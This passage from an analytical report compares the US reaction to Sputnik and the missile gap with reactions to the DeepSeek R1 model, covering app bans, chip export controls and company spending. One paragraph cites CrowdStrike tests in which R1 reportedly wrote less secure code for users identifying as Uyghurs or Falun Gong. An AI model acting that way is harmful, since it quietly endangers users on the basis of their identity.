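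The panel also proposed increasing the first American ICBM force from 80 to 600. It wanted 240 intermediate-range missiles instead of 60, though these could reach the Soviet Union only from bases overseas. It asked the Navy to speed up Polaris, and it wanted ICBM bases that could withstand a nearby explosion. All this would cost $19 billion over five years, when the defence budget was $38 billion a year. Air defences and fallout shelters would cost another $25 billion.

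The panel's members complained that they had "too few solid facts" about Soviet forces, but still predicted that the danger would come in 1959 or early 1960. The historian David Snead, quoted in Cornell University Press' *Eisenhower for Our Time*, faults them for not asking how likely the Soviets were to risk an attack.

Eisenhower accepted only part of the programme. In minutes posted online by the advocacy group ICAAD, he told General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that he was most interested in bomber alert and the power to retaliate. Twining replied that 15 bombers would need about 20 minutes to leave a base under ideal conditions, which was too slow for all but the best-placed bases. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the NSC responded formally in January 1958 by asking for a year of further reports on air defence, retaliation and shelters.

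Cornell University Press estimates that Sputnik, the Gaither report and Democratic claims about missiles raised defence spending by about $2 billion. The Gaither panel had wanted $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Eisenhower had good reason not to buy 600 early ICBMs, because crews had to fuel the first models just before launch, and the solid-fuelled Minuteman, which could wait in an underground silo, would soon make them obsolete. American missile spending had grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, mostly before Sputnik. The alarm mainly increased the number of projects that went ahead together. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that received initial or faster funding at the same time.

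The United States eventually placed 105 intermediate-range missiles in Europe: 60 Thors in Britain and 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. Eisenhower had agreed in principle with Britain on the Thors in March 1957, before Sputnik, but NATO accepted a wider plan that December, at the height of the alarm. The missiles stood in the open and took time to fuel, so a Soviet attack could easily destroy them. Soviet planners could see that they were most useful to a country that fired first.

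### Kennedy's missiles

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a main theme of his 1960 campaign. In *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Reeves says Kennedy's most powerful line was that Americans faced a gap "on which we are gambling with our survival". Kennedy beat Richard Nixon by fewer than 120,000 votes out of 68 million. Almost any issue could have decided an election that close, so nobody can show that the missile gap did.

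Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, spent his first weeks in office trying to measure the gap. In WGBH's later interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that he and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, found it was "exactly the reverse" of what people believed. He remembered about 6,000 American strategic warheads, most of them on bombers, against some 300 Soviet ones. In February 1961 he told reporters what they had found, in a briefing he thought was off the record. Kennedy saw the headline in the New York Times and telephoned McNamara in a fury, according to Reeves. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* called the episode the administration's first flap.

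McNamara began adding missiles at once, before the intelligence agencies had firm figures. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, an official guide to Kennedy's defence papers, records that in February he sped up five Polaris submarines by ten months and proposed $2 billion more for nuclear and conventional forces. He favoured Polaris because the Soviets could not find and destroy its submarines. He also proposed doubling Minuteman production capacity, in case he wanted more missiles later.

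McNamara's main plan, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, followed in September. In it, he estimated that the Soviets had 25 to 50 ICBM launchers, more than the 10 to 25 that the agencies settled on that month. He wrote that the Soviets were building at a deliberate pace and would probably have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964. He still recommended a much larger American force.

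| Plan or force | Minuteman | Polaris missiles | Soviet ICBM launchers at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's goal, January 1961 | 540 by mid-1964 | 304, on 19 submarines | 4 (mid-1961) |
| McNamara's plan, September 1961 | 1,000 by mid-1967 | 656 | 10–25 (estimate) |
| Air Force and Navy requests, September 1961 | 2,600 by mid-1967 | 720 | 10–25 (estimate) |
| Final force, 1967 | 1,000 | 656 | about 700 |

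For mid-1964, McNamara planned 600 Minuteman missiles, only 60 more than Eisenhower, and 288 Polaris missiles. Kennedy's administration seems to have doubled Eisenhower's force because Eisenhower's Minuteman goal was for an earlier date. Nearly all the difference came after mid-1964, and Nixon might have ordered more missiles by then too if he had been president.

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how many missiles to build. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS*, LeMay (1961) objected for the Air Force that nothing justified going so far below what the services wanted. McNamara recalled that SAC's commander had asked for 10,000 Minuteman missiles and the Air Force for 3,000, while the White House adviser Carl Kaysen thought about 400 would do. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen called the missile numbers the administration's most important strategic decision. In November,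 in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy*, Taylor asked the president to decide whether the programme was too small (as the services believed), too big (as some of his own staff believed) or about right. Kaysen and the Budget Bureau argued unsuccessfully for cuts.

McNamara argued that the forces the services wanted would cost about $10 billion more over five years than his own and add little. He assumed that the Soviets would strike first and effectively. By his middle estimate for 1967, either force could still destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities after such an attack. The extra missiles would mainly hit more Soviet bases and missile sites.

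In the interview, McNamara defended the figure of 1,000 by saying that new missiles took five to seven years to order, build and deploy. He therefore had to plan for the most the Soviets might plausibly build in that time, while Kaysen had planned for what they would probably build. But in 1961 McNamara had written to Kennedy that a Minuteman would soon take about 26 months to deliver, and that the United States would learn of a larger Soviet force in time to respond. If that was true, he could have ordered fewer missiles and waited. Politics may explain why he did not. McNamara remembered constant pressure from Congress to buy more, and Kennedy had just won an election after warning that the country had too few.

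### Khrushchev's bluff

Khrushchev encouraged Americans to overestimate his missile force. Within days of Sputnik he told the New York Times that only "technically ignorant people" could doubt that he had an ICBM, and by 1959 he was claiming mass production. In January 1960 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men and argued that missiles made up for them. The boasts gave him some of the influence of a large missile force without the expense, but they also gave the United States a reason to build one of its own.

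Gilpatric publicly called Khrushchev's bluff in a speech in Virginia on 21 October 1961. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States would have forces at least as powerful as those the Soviets could use in the attack. Bird and Bird write that the corrected intelligence "punctured" Khrushchev's deception during a crisis over Berlin.

Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in May 1962, seven months after Gilpatric's speech. The speech may not have been the cause, because Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had and learned from Gilpatric only that the Americans knew it too. In his memoirs, he said he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but also to make the balance of power more equal. Historians who have worked in Soviet archives, such as Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, take both motives seriously.

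The make-up of the Soviet forces supports the second motive. In October 1963, the intelligence agencies counted about 675 launch positions for missiles that could reach Europe but not America, and only 105 to 120 working ICBM launchers (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, 1963). Moving some of the shorter-range missiles to Cuba was the quickest way to aim more missiles at the United States.

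It is harder to show that American superiority caused the later Soviet build-up. The agencies reported in 1963 that the Soviets had begun all 18 known ICBM complexes before December 1961, so they had probably started most of them before Gilpatric spoke. Work then stopped for part of 1962, apparently for technical reasons, and the large expansion came in the mid-1960s with newer missiles. After the Cuban crisis the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. His remark is good evidence of resentment, but not of how Moscow chose the number of missiles to build.

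The Soviet defence industry's need for steady production may also have driven the build-up. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, quoted in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), concluded that the Soviets responded to improvements in the quality of American weapons, but that this need did more to determine how many weapons they built. The study covers 1965 to 1985, so it better explains why the build-up continued than why it began.

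### McNamara against Wohlstetter

McNamara became the best-known critic of the build-up he had ordered. In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, he described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He argued that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviets would build more missiles to overcome it. Planners on each side had to prepare for "a worst plausible case" (McNamara, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, 1967). He said he had done the same in 1961, when the Soviets had few missiles but could have built many, so the United States built up its own arsenal as insurance. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed so large an arsenal. He also said that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one.

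The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this account in a 1974 article, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" He argued that after the missile gap, American officials had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles, and that their budgets had not simply followed their estimates. He wrote that officials "sometimes overestimate, and sometimes underestimate, and sometimes even get it right" (quoted in Trachtenberg and colleagues).

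Wohlstetter was right that the later estimates were too low. In October 1963 the agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969 and saw no sign that the Soviets wanted to match the United States. When the Soviets had 400 or 500 ICBMs, a newspaper report, *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, still predicted that they would stop somewhat below the American total of 1,050. The Soviets passed 1,000 in 1969 and had about 1,600 launchers in service or under construction by 1972.

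He was also largely right about spending. In McNamara's 1961 plan, the cost of long-range nuclear forces fell from $9.3 billion in the 1962 budget to $4.1 billion in 1967, though partly because he had scheduled most of the buying for the early years. A planning paper in the National Security Archive shows the United States reaching 1,710 missile launchers by 1968 and staying there until 1972, even as the Soviet force grew. But launcher counts alone understate the American build-up. The same paper shows the number of warheads on American missiles rising from 1,400 in 1966 to over 4,000 in 1972, because the newer missiles would carry several each.

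Trachtenberg and colleagues find no evidence that American restraint ever produced Soviet restraint. Richard Perle, a defence official under President Reagan, told them that McNamara had even helped the Soviets by stopping at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, since they could then design their forces against a fixed number of targets. The study defends American nuclear modernization and relies heavily on interviews with former officials, many of whom had worked on such programmes. It also starts in the late 1960s, too late to test the effects of the missile gap fear. An official Pentagon history from 1981, which the study quotes, is more balanced. It rejects the idea that either country built forces only in direct reaction to the other, but finds "complex patterns of mutual influence".

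McNamara and Wohlstetter were partly arguing about different years. Between 1957 and 1961, American officials overestimated the Soviet force and ordered more missiles. Later they underestimated it and kept their own number of launchers steady. Wohlstetter gives good evidence that the arms race did not always work as McNamara described, but he does not show that McNamara was wrong about 1961.

### Were the missiles worth building anyway?

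The United States had good reason to replace its bombers even without a missile gap. In 1957 SAC had 31 bases, and an enemy would not need hundreds of missiles to threaten them. A missile in a silo or under the sea can survive an attack, so a president does not have to launch it on a warning that may be false. McNamara's plan was partly to replace bombers with missiles. Between 1961 and 1967 he meant to increase ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 to 1,887 and reduce bombers from 1,720 to 710. He recalled that the total number of strategic warheads fell from about 6,000 to 4,800 over the decade.

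This justifies the kind of missile better than the number. In 1967 McNamara said that 400 weapons could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Not all of these would survive a Soviet attack and reach their targets. By his middle estimate of 1961, about 36 percent would:

2,200 × 0.36 ≈ 800

That is twice as many as he needed. In his most pessimistic case only about 15 percent, or some 340, would arrive, slightly fewer than he needed. So the force was excessive unless almost everything went wrong. McNamara later went further, saying that he had set the standard of damage far above what would have deterred Soviet leaders and that the United States had bought "a much larger force than we needed for deterrence".

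### The security dilemma

The missile gap is a good example of the "security dilemma", a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. When one country arms to make itself safer, its rival becomes less safe and arms in turn. Both can end up worse off even if neither wants a war.

The Gaither panel came close to describing the problem. It noted that a surprise attack by either country's bombers might almost completely disarm the other. The panel wanted to put American bombers on alert, which would make the United States safer. But it added that the United States would then be able to "carry out a decisive attack even if surprised", while the Soviet bombers would still be exposed.

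Minuteman created the same difficulty. McNamara rejected a force that could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because he thought such a force was almost certainly impossible to achieve and would risk "the provocation of an arms race". Yet by his middle estimate for 1967, American forces could destroy 82 percent of unprotected Soviet ICBM sites even after the Soviets had struck first. In 1963, 80 to 85 percent of the Soviet ICBM force was in such sites. An American first strike would have done more damage. Soviet planners could count American missiles but had no way to verify McNamara's intentions.

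American discussions were not always reassuring either. According to a document described in The American Prospect (1994), Kennedy asked his military advisers in July 1961 whether anyone had assessed the damage a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. Allen Dulles told him that an attack in the winter of 1962 would be much less effective because it would involve considerably fewer missiles. By September 1963 Kennedy and his senior advisers agreed that such an attack would be futile, but they reached that view in secret.

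Uncertainty about numbers makes the dilemma worse. Suppose a country has 100 missiles, but its rival can tell only that it has between 100 and 300. A cautious rival builds 300. The first country now faces three times its own force and has a real reason to build more. Soviet secrecy worked this way. It hid Khrushchev's weakness but also kept him from proving that he was not building hundreds of missiles.

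The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that countries can escape much of the security dilemma if they can protect themselves with weapons that do not threaten their rivals' forces. Polaris came fairly close, since its missiles were hard to find but not accurate enough to be much use against silos. McNamara applied the same reasoning to the Soviet side. When the journalist Stewart Alsop told him that the Soviets were beginning to protect their missile sites, he answered "thank God" and explained that leaders who expected to lose their missiles in an attack might fire them first in a crisis. Senator Everett Dirksen demanded McNamara's resignation over the remark.

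The security dilemma explains only part of the build-up, because it assumes that both countries mainly wanted to be safe. A document collection from the National Security Archive (2021) describes both as unwilling to be inferior and also eager for an advantage. Khrushchev had used his supposed missiles to press the Western powers to leave Berlin, and accurate counts of Soviet missiles would not have removed that reason for alarm.

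## What did governments and companies do after R1?

R1 led many governments to ban DeepSeek's app from official devices. The United States first tightened and then loosened its rules on selling AI chips to China, and American companies spent more on data centres. Most of these larger steps had begun before R1 or had other causes.

The Stargate plan cannot have been a reaction to R1. On 21 January 2025, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced that the companies would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. DeepSeek had released R1 only the day before, and alarm about it did not start until almost a week later.

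### Bans on the app

Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot on 30 January 2025, and Texas banned it from state government devices the next day. According to Taboga, Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems on 4 February. The Czech Republic followed in July, after its cybersecurity agency found that DeepSeek "almost certainly" collected chat histories and details of users' devices, according to *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025) by the Washington think tank FDD.

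Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a bill in February to keep DeepSeek's app off federal devices, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Bill Seeks to Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices*. Trump seemed less worried. *Bipartisan effort to ban DeepSeek on government devices amid national security concerns* quotes him calling DeepSeek "a good development" and a cheaper way to use AI.

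Congress later put narrower bans into the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The Pentagon may not use or buy AI systems from DeepSeek or High-Flyer, and the intelligence agencies must remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Pentagon's ban also applies to its contractors, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would cover all federal agencies, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026.

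The intelligence agencies' ban applies to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. This addresses the main danger, because the app sends what users type to servers in China, while running R1 on one's own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek.

The Pentagon's ban covers DeepSeek's AI systems in general, so it seems to include the weights. A letter from the House Select Committee on China cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike, in which R1 wrote less secure code for users who identified themselves as Uyghurs or followers of Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could not establish why, but a fault like this could remain in a downloaded copy, which is some reason to ban the weights too.

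Few officials had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, so R1 caused these bans, but they had more to do with the app's popularity and its Chinese servers than with R1's ability. Congress had banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from federal devices in 2022 for similar reasons. The DeepSeek bans left private users free to use its models. One version of DeepSeek's V3 was the fifth most used model on OpenRouter in 2025, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek rocked Silicon Valley in January 2025*.

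### The Select Committee's case against DeepSeek

On 16 April 2025 the House of Representatives' bipartisan Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which calls DeepSeek "a profound threat" to national security. The committee accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips.

DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores users' information in China, which supports the charge about data. The House Select Committee on China went further and wrote that the data passed through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Security researchers had found code in DeepSeek's login page that linked to China Mobile, but the committee conceded that the extent of any transmission was "unconfirmed".

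The committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models in breach of their terms of use. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek's employees had bypassed safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. The claim is serious because o1's hidden reasoning was what a rival would most want to copy, but OpenAI is a competitor of DeepSeek and outsiders cannot check its account.

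Citing an estimate from SemiAnalysis, the committee reported that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted". But DeepSeek could have obtained most of them legally before the restrictions began.

| Nvidia chip | Estimated number at DeepSeek | When the United States restricted sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | October 2022 |
| H100 | 10,000 | October 2022 |
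| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 |

High-Flyer bought its A100s before the first export controls. If the estimate is right, only the H100s, a sixth of the total, point to smuggling or some other way around the rules.

The committee suspected that banned chips had reached China through Singapore. Police there had arrested nine people and prosecutors had charged three in a case the committee linked to DeepSeek. It also noted that customers in Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024, while chips shipped there accounted for less than 2 percent. The gap is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling, because international companies often pay through a Singapore office for equipment they use elsewhere.

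### Chip rules tightened, then loosened

The committee had used R1 to argue for tighter chip controls before it published the report. On 29 January, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025) asked Trump's national security adviser to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. They wrote that DeepSeek had used the H20 extensively for its new model, although DeepSeek reported training the model on H800s.

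They had a better argument for restricting the H20, based on its memory speed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the chip as a modified H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory. It calculates at about a seventh of the H100's speed, which kept it within the export limits, but it reads from its memory faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model is answering questions, because the chip must fetch the model's active parameters again for each new token, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The success of models like R1 therefore made the H20 more valuable than its calculating speed suggested.

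On 15 April the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling H20s to China without a licence, which FDD (2025) describes as a ban. The committee's report cannot have caused the restriction, because it came out a day later, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* points out. Another round of tightening was likely even without R1, since Washington had tightened the controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and again five days before R1's release, and Trump had ordered a review of export controls on the day of the release. But R1 probably helped make the H20 the target.

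The administration then changed course. In July it agreed to allow H20 sales, and in August it approved them on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent payment.

American law forbids the government to charge fees in connection with export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government therefore collected the payment as an import tariff. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to come to the United States for testing, incur the tariff on arrival and then go on to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the legality of this arrangement debatable. It adds that chip companies have little reason to sue, because the government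 could refuse their licences if they won.

Officials defended the sales as good for American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, promised in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) to consider H200 licence applications case by case. Applicants had to show, among other things, that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips.

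Trade talks and lobbying explain the loosening better than R1 does. In July 2025 the United States had also dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the H200 decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

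Few H200s reached China at first, partly because Beijing did not want its companies to rely on them. Nvidia had sold none there by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China began letting in limited numbers in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

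In November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. Even if each had received 10,000 chips, the total would have been only one-sixth of the number in storage.

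That month the administration also tightened the rules on renting American chips in foreign data centres, which Chinese companies can do without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop them from using such arrangements to get round the controls. According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), foreign data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries must identify the end users. Chip sales to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, also face extra licensing requirements.

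The Select Committee had asked for controls on remote access nineteen months earlier, in its DeepSeek report. But the Biden administration had proposed such controls before R1, and the Trump administration had withdrawn them in 2025. By the time of the new rule, officials also had a more recent reason to act, because they suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

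### How R1 served both sides of the chip argument

Supporters of tighter controls argued that R1 was the result of Washington closing loopholes too slowly. DeepSeek had trained its models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall just outside the 2022 limits. The leaders of the House Select Committee on China also cited Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the embargo on advanced chips, and said that they "respectfully" rejected the claim that R1 had discredited the controls. A year later the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, was still citing DeepSeek when he demanded strict enforcement of the H200 rules "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether", according to the committee.

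They were right that the H800 was a loophole, but closing it in 2022 might not have stopped V3, R1's base model. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and High-Flyer already had about 10,000 A100s. If each A100 managed 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about a third of its top speed, the final run would have taken:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁴) = 3.3 million seconds, or about 38 days

This figure is only rough, because it assumes that DeepSeek could have used all the A100s at once, and because V3's design took advantage of features that only newer chips have. An earlier ban would still have slowed experiments and left DeepSeek with fewer chips to serve its customers, but it could not have taken away the chips High-Flyer already owned.

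Opponents of the controls argued instead that a Chinese company had nearly matched OpenAI in spite of them. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure. Some opponents also argued that refusing to sell chips encouraged China to make its own, while selling them would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

R1 is weak evidence that the controls had failed, because DeepSeek had acquired its H800s before Washington restricted them. The argument about dependence does not rest on R1, and events since 2025 have partly tested it. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing limited imports and encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The research firm TrendForce, which CSIS cites, expected Chinese suppliers to hold half of China's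 AI chip market in 2026.

Loosening the controls therefore did not make China stop pursuing self-sufficiency, which had been official policy since at least 2014. Opponents of the controls can reply that Beijing had already learned from years of restrictions not to trust American suppliers. That may be true, but nobody can test what China would have done without the 2022 controls.

### The Action Plan and federal science

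The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Trump had ordered it on 23 January, before the market fell, so the alarm over R1 did not cause it. The passages on open models look more like a response. In them, the White House said that America needed "leading open models founded on American values" and that such models could become world standards in business and research. The Select Committee had warned that China was using cheap open models to win customers, and had proposed barring federal agencies from buying them, but the White House also wanted Americans to build better ones.

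The plan called for denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power. Only days earlier, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China. David Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that chip policy had "become less clear" and that the administration had not carried out this part of the plan.

Federal funding for open models was modest. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation put $75 million into a project at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build open models for scientists. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to combine the department's supercomputers and scientific data into a system for AI-assisted research. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project rather than to the response to Sputnik. R1, released ten months earlier, may have helped persuade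 officials that AI was urgent, but it is hard to connect the programme to that one model.

### What American companies did

Sam Altman reacted to R1 on 27 January 2025 by promising that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, but it had already shown the model in December and planned to release it in January. In February the company began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, which looks like a direct response to R1 because R1's users could already see its reasoning.

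In June OpenAI cut the price of o3, its strongest reasoning model, by 80 percent, to $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's prices were probably one reason, but Google was also selling cheaper models, and AI prices had been falling for years.

R1's influence is easiest to see in OpenAI's return to open models. On 31 January Altman told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the subject. In August it released GPT-OSS, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Taboga also lists Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as American open-weight models that followed R1, but both companies had released earlier versions in 2024. Meta, the best-known American supplier of open models before R1, became more hesitant. In July 2025 its head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

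Taboga compares these releases to the way software companies adapted to free software in the 1990s. A company can give away a model and still earn money from the computers that run it, the tools around it and its relationship with customers. The closed models of the four leading American laboratories accounted for 64 percent of use on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 62 percent a year later. Their share then fell to 23 percent by July 2026, although their total use was nearly forty times its level when R1 came out. The timing suggests that later models, not R1, took most of the lost share.

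American companies did not cut spending on data centres. Meta announced on 24 January 2025 that it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion that year. In early February, after they had had time to consider R1, Alphabet said it expected to spend about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. All three spent more than planned: about $72 billion at Meta, $91 billion at Alphabet and $131 billion at Amazon. Demand continued to grow in 2026, and in August Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue had more than doubled to $89 billion, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026).

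This spending began before R1, but R1 gave executives a new way to defend it. As investors grew alarmed, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Nadella predicted that people would use AI much more as it became cheaper.

### China's response

Chinese leaders noticed DeepSeek before most American investors did. On 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release, Liang was among the business people and experts whom Premier Li Qiang asked for their views on the government's annual report.

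On 17 February Xi Jinping held a meeting in Beijing for the heads of private companies, including Liang, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Xi had last held such a meeting in 2018. The government had since cracked down on technology companies, and private investment had weakened. In October 2024 the government published a draft law to protect private business, so it was already trying to win entrepreneurs back before R1. R1 probably influenced the guest list and the mood more than the decision to hold the meeting.

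That month, local governments, state companies and hospitals hurried to install DeepSeek's models. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" based on the models to help officials with paperwork. R1 caused this rush, and its open weights made it easier. Li had announced "AI Plus", the national campaign to spread AI through the economy, in March 2024, before R1's release.

After R1's success, the people who had built it also faced new restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or be detained by American officials. In March The Information, an American technology publication, reported that some DeepSeek employees had had to hand in their passports. R1 very likely prompted the limits at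 DeepSeek, since few people had previously thought its employees important enough to guard.

In March 2025 Xinhua wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI, according to Liu and Widder. But Beijing's conduct suggests that the controls still affected it. After Washington approved the H20 chip, China raised security concerns about it and accused Nvidia of breaking the terms of an earlier competition ruling. The Congressional Research Service thought that China might be using such measures to press for better chips. China was also reportedly asking Washington to relax the controls on the fast memory that AI chips need, which it would have had little reason to do if the controls had completely failed.

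### Compared with the response to Sputnik

In the year after R1, the US federal government did not respond with anything on the scale of NASA, ARPA or the National Defense Education Act of 1958. The clearest results in federal law were the two bans on DeepSeek in the defence act.

DeepSeek depended on Nvidia's chips, so restricting their sale was an obvious policy for Washington in 2025. The United States could not have slowed the Soviet rocket program this way in 1957, because Soviet rockets did not depend on American parts. Restricting chip sales also cost the Treasury very little, whereas building NASA took billions of dollars.

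Federal research funding nearly doubled as a share of GDP in the years after Sputnik, but no similar increase followed R1. In May 2025, four months after R1, the White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, while protecting research on AI and quantum computing. Congress refused and in January 2026 gave the agency about $8.75 billion.

Private companies invested on a scale comparable to the space race. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together invested about $294 billion in 2025, or roughly 1 percent of American GDP. NASA's budget was about 0.7 percent of GDP in 1966, its peak year. This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' effort, because their total includes warehouses and buildings abroad. The companies were also building mainly for their own customers, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute large benefits for the whole economy to civilian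 research funded by the government.

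## Do other technological surprises show the same pattern?

Four other cases partly resemble Sputnik and R1. Specialists usually had some warning, and people who already had a plan usually used the alarm to promote it. But the size of the reaction had little to do with the size of the achievement. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project helped start a billion-dollar American programme, though it never delivered what it promised. A Chinese weapon test that largely worked changed very little. The most recent case is the July 2026 release of the Chinese AI model Kimi K3, which coincided with a market fall about as large as R1's and started a dispute in Washington that was still going on in November.

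### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign scientists to Tokyo to hear about a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The planners hoped it would eventually translate languages and understand speech. Work began in 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi.

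Japan had announced a plan but had not demonstrated a capability. Americans took the plan seriously because Japanese companies had just captured most of the world market for the newest memory chips. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing and called for a national effort to respond. Feigenbaum, who had co-founded companies that sold AI software, stood to gain from such an effort.

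That year DARPA, as ARPA was by then known, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts its cost at about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA paid for research on chips, parallel computers and AI, and promised the armed services a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Its managers had their own reasons for wanting such a programme, but the Japanese plan helped them persuade Congress to support it, much as Sputnik had helped the supporters of federal aid to education.

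Neither country achieved its main goals. The Japanese institute had working parallel computers by 1992, but ordinary microprocessors had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialized machines, and the ministry gave the software away. DARPA's vehicle could follow a road slowly but was no use to the Army, though later work on robot cars drew on the research. The American mistake was more like the missile gap than the reaction to Sputnik, because people treated a rival's stated intention, combined with its real industrial strength, as a forecast.

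### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

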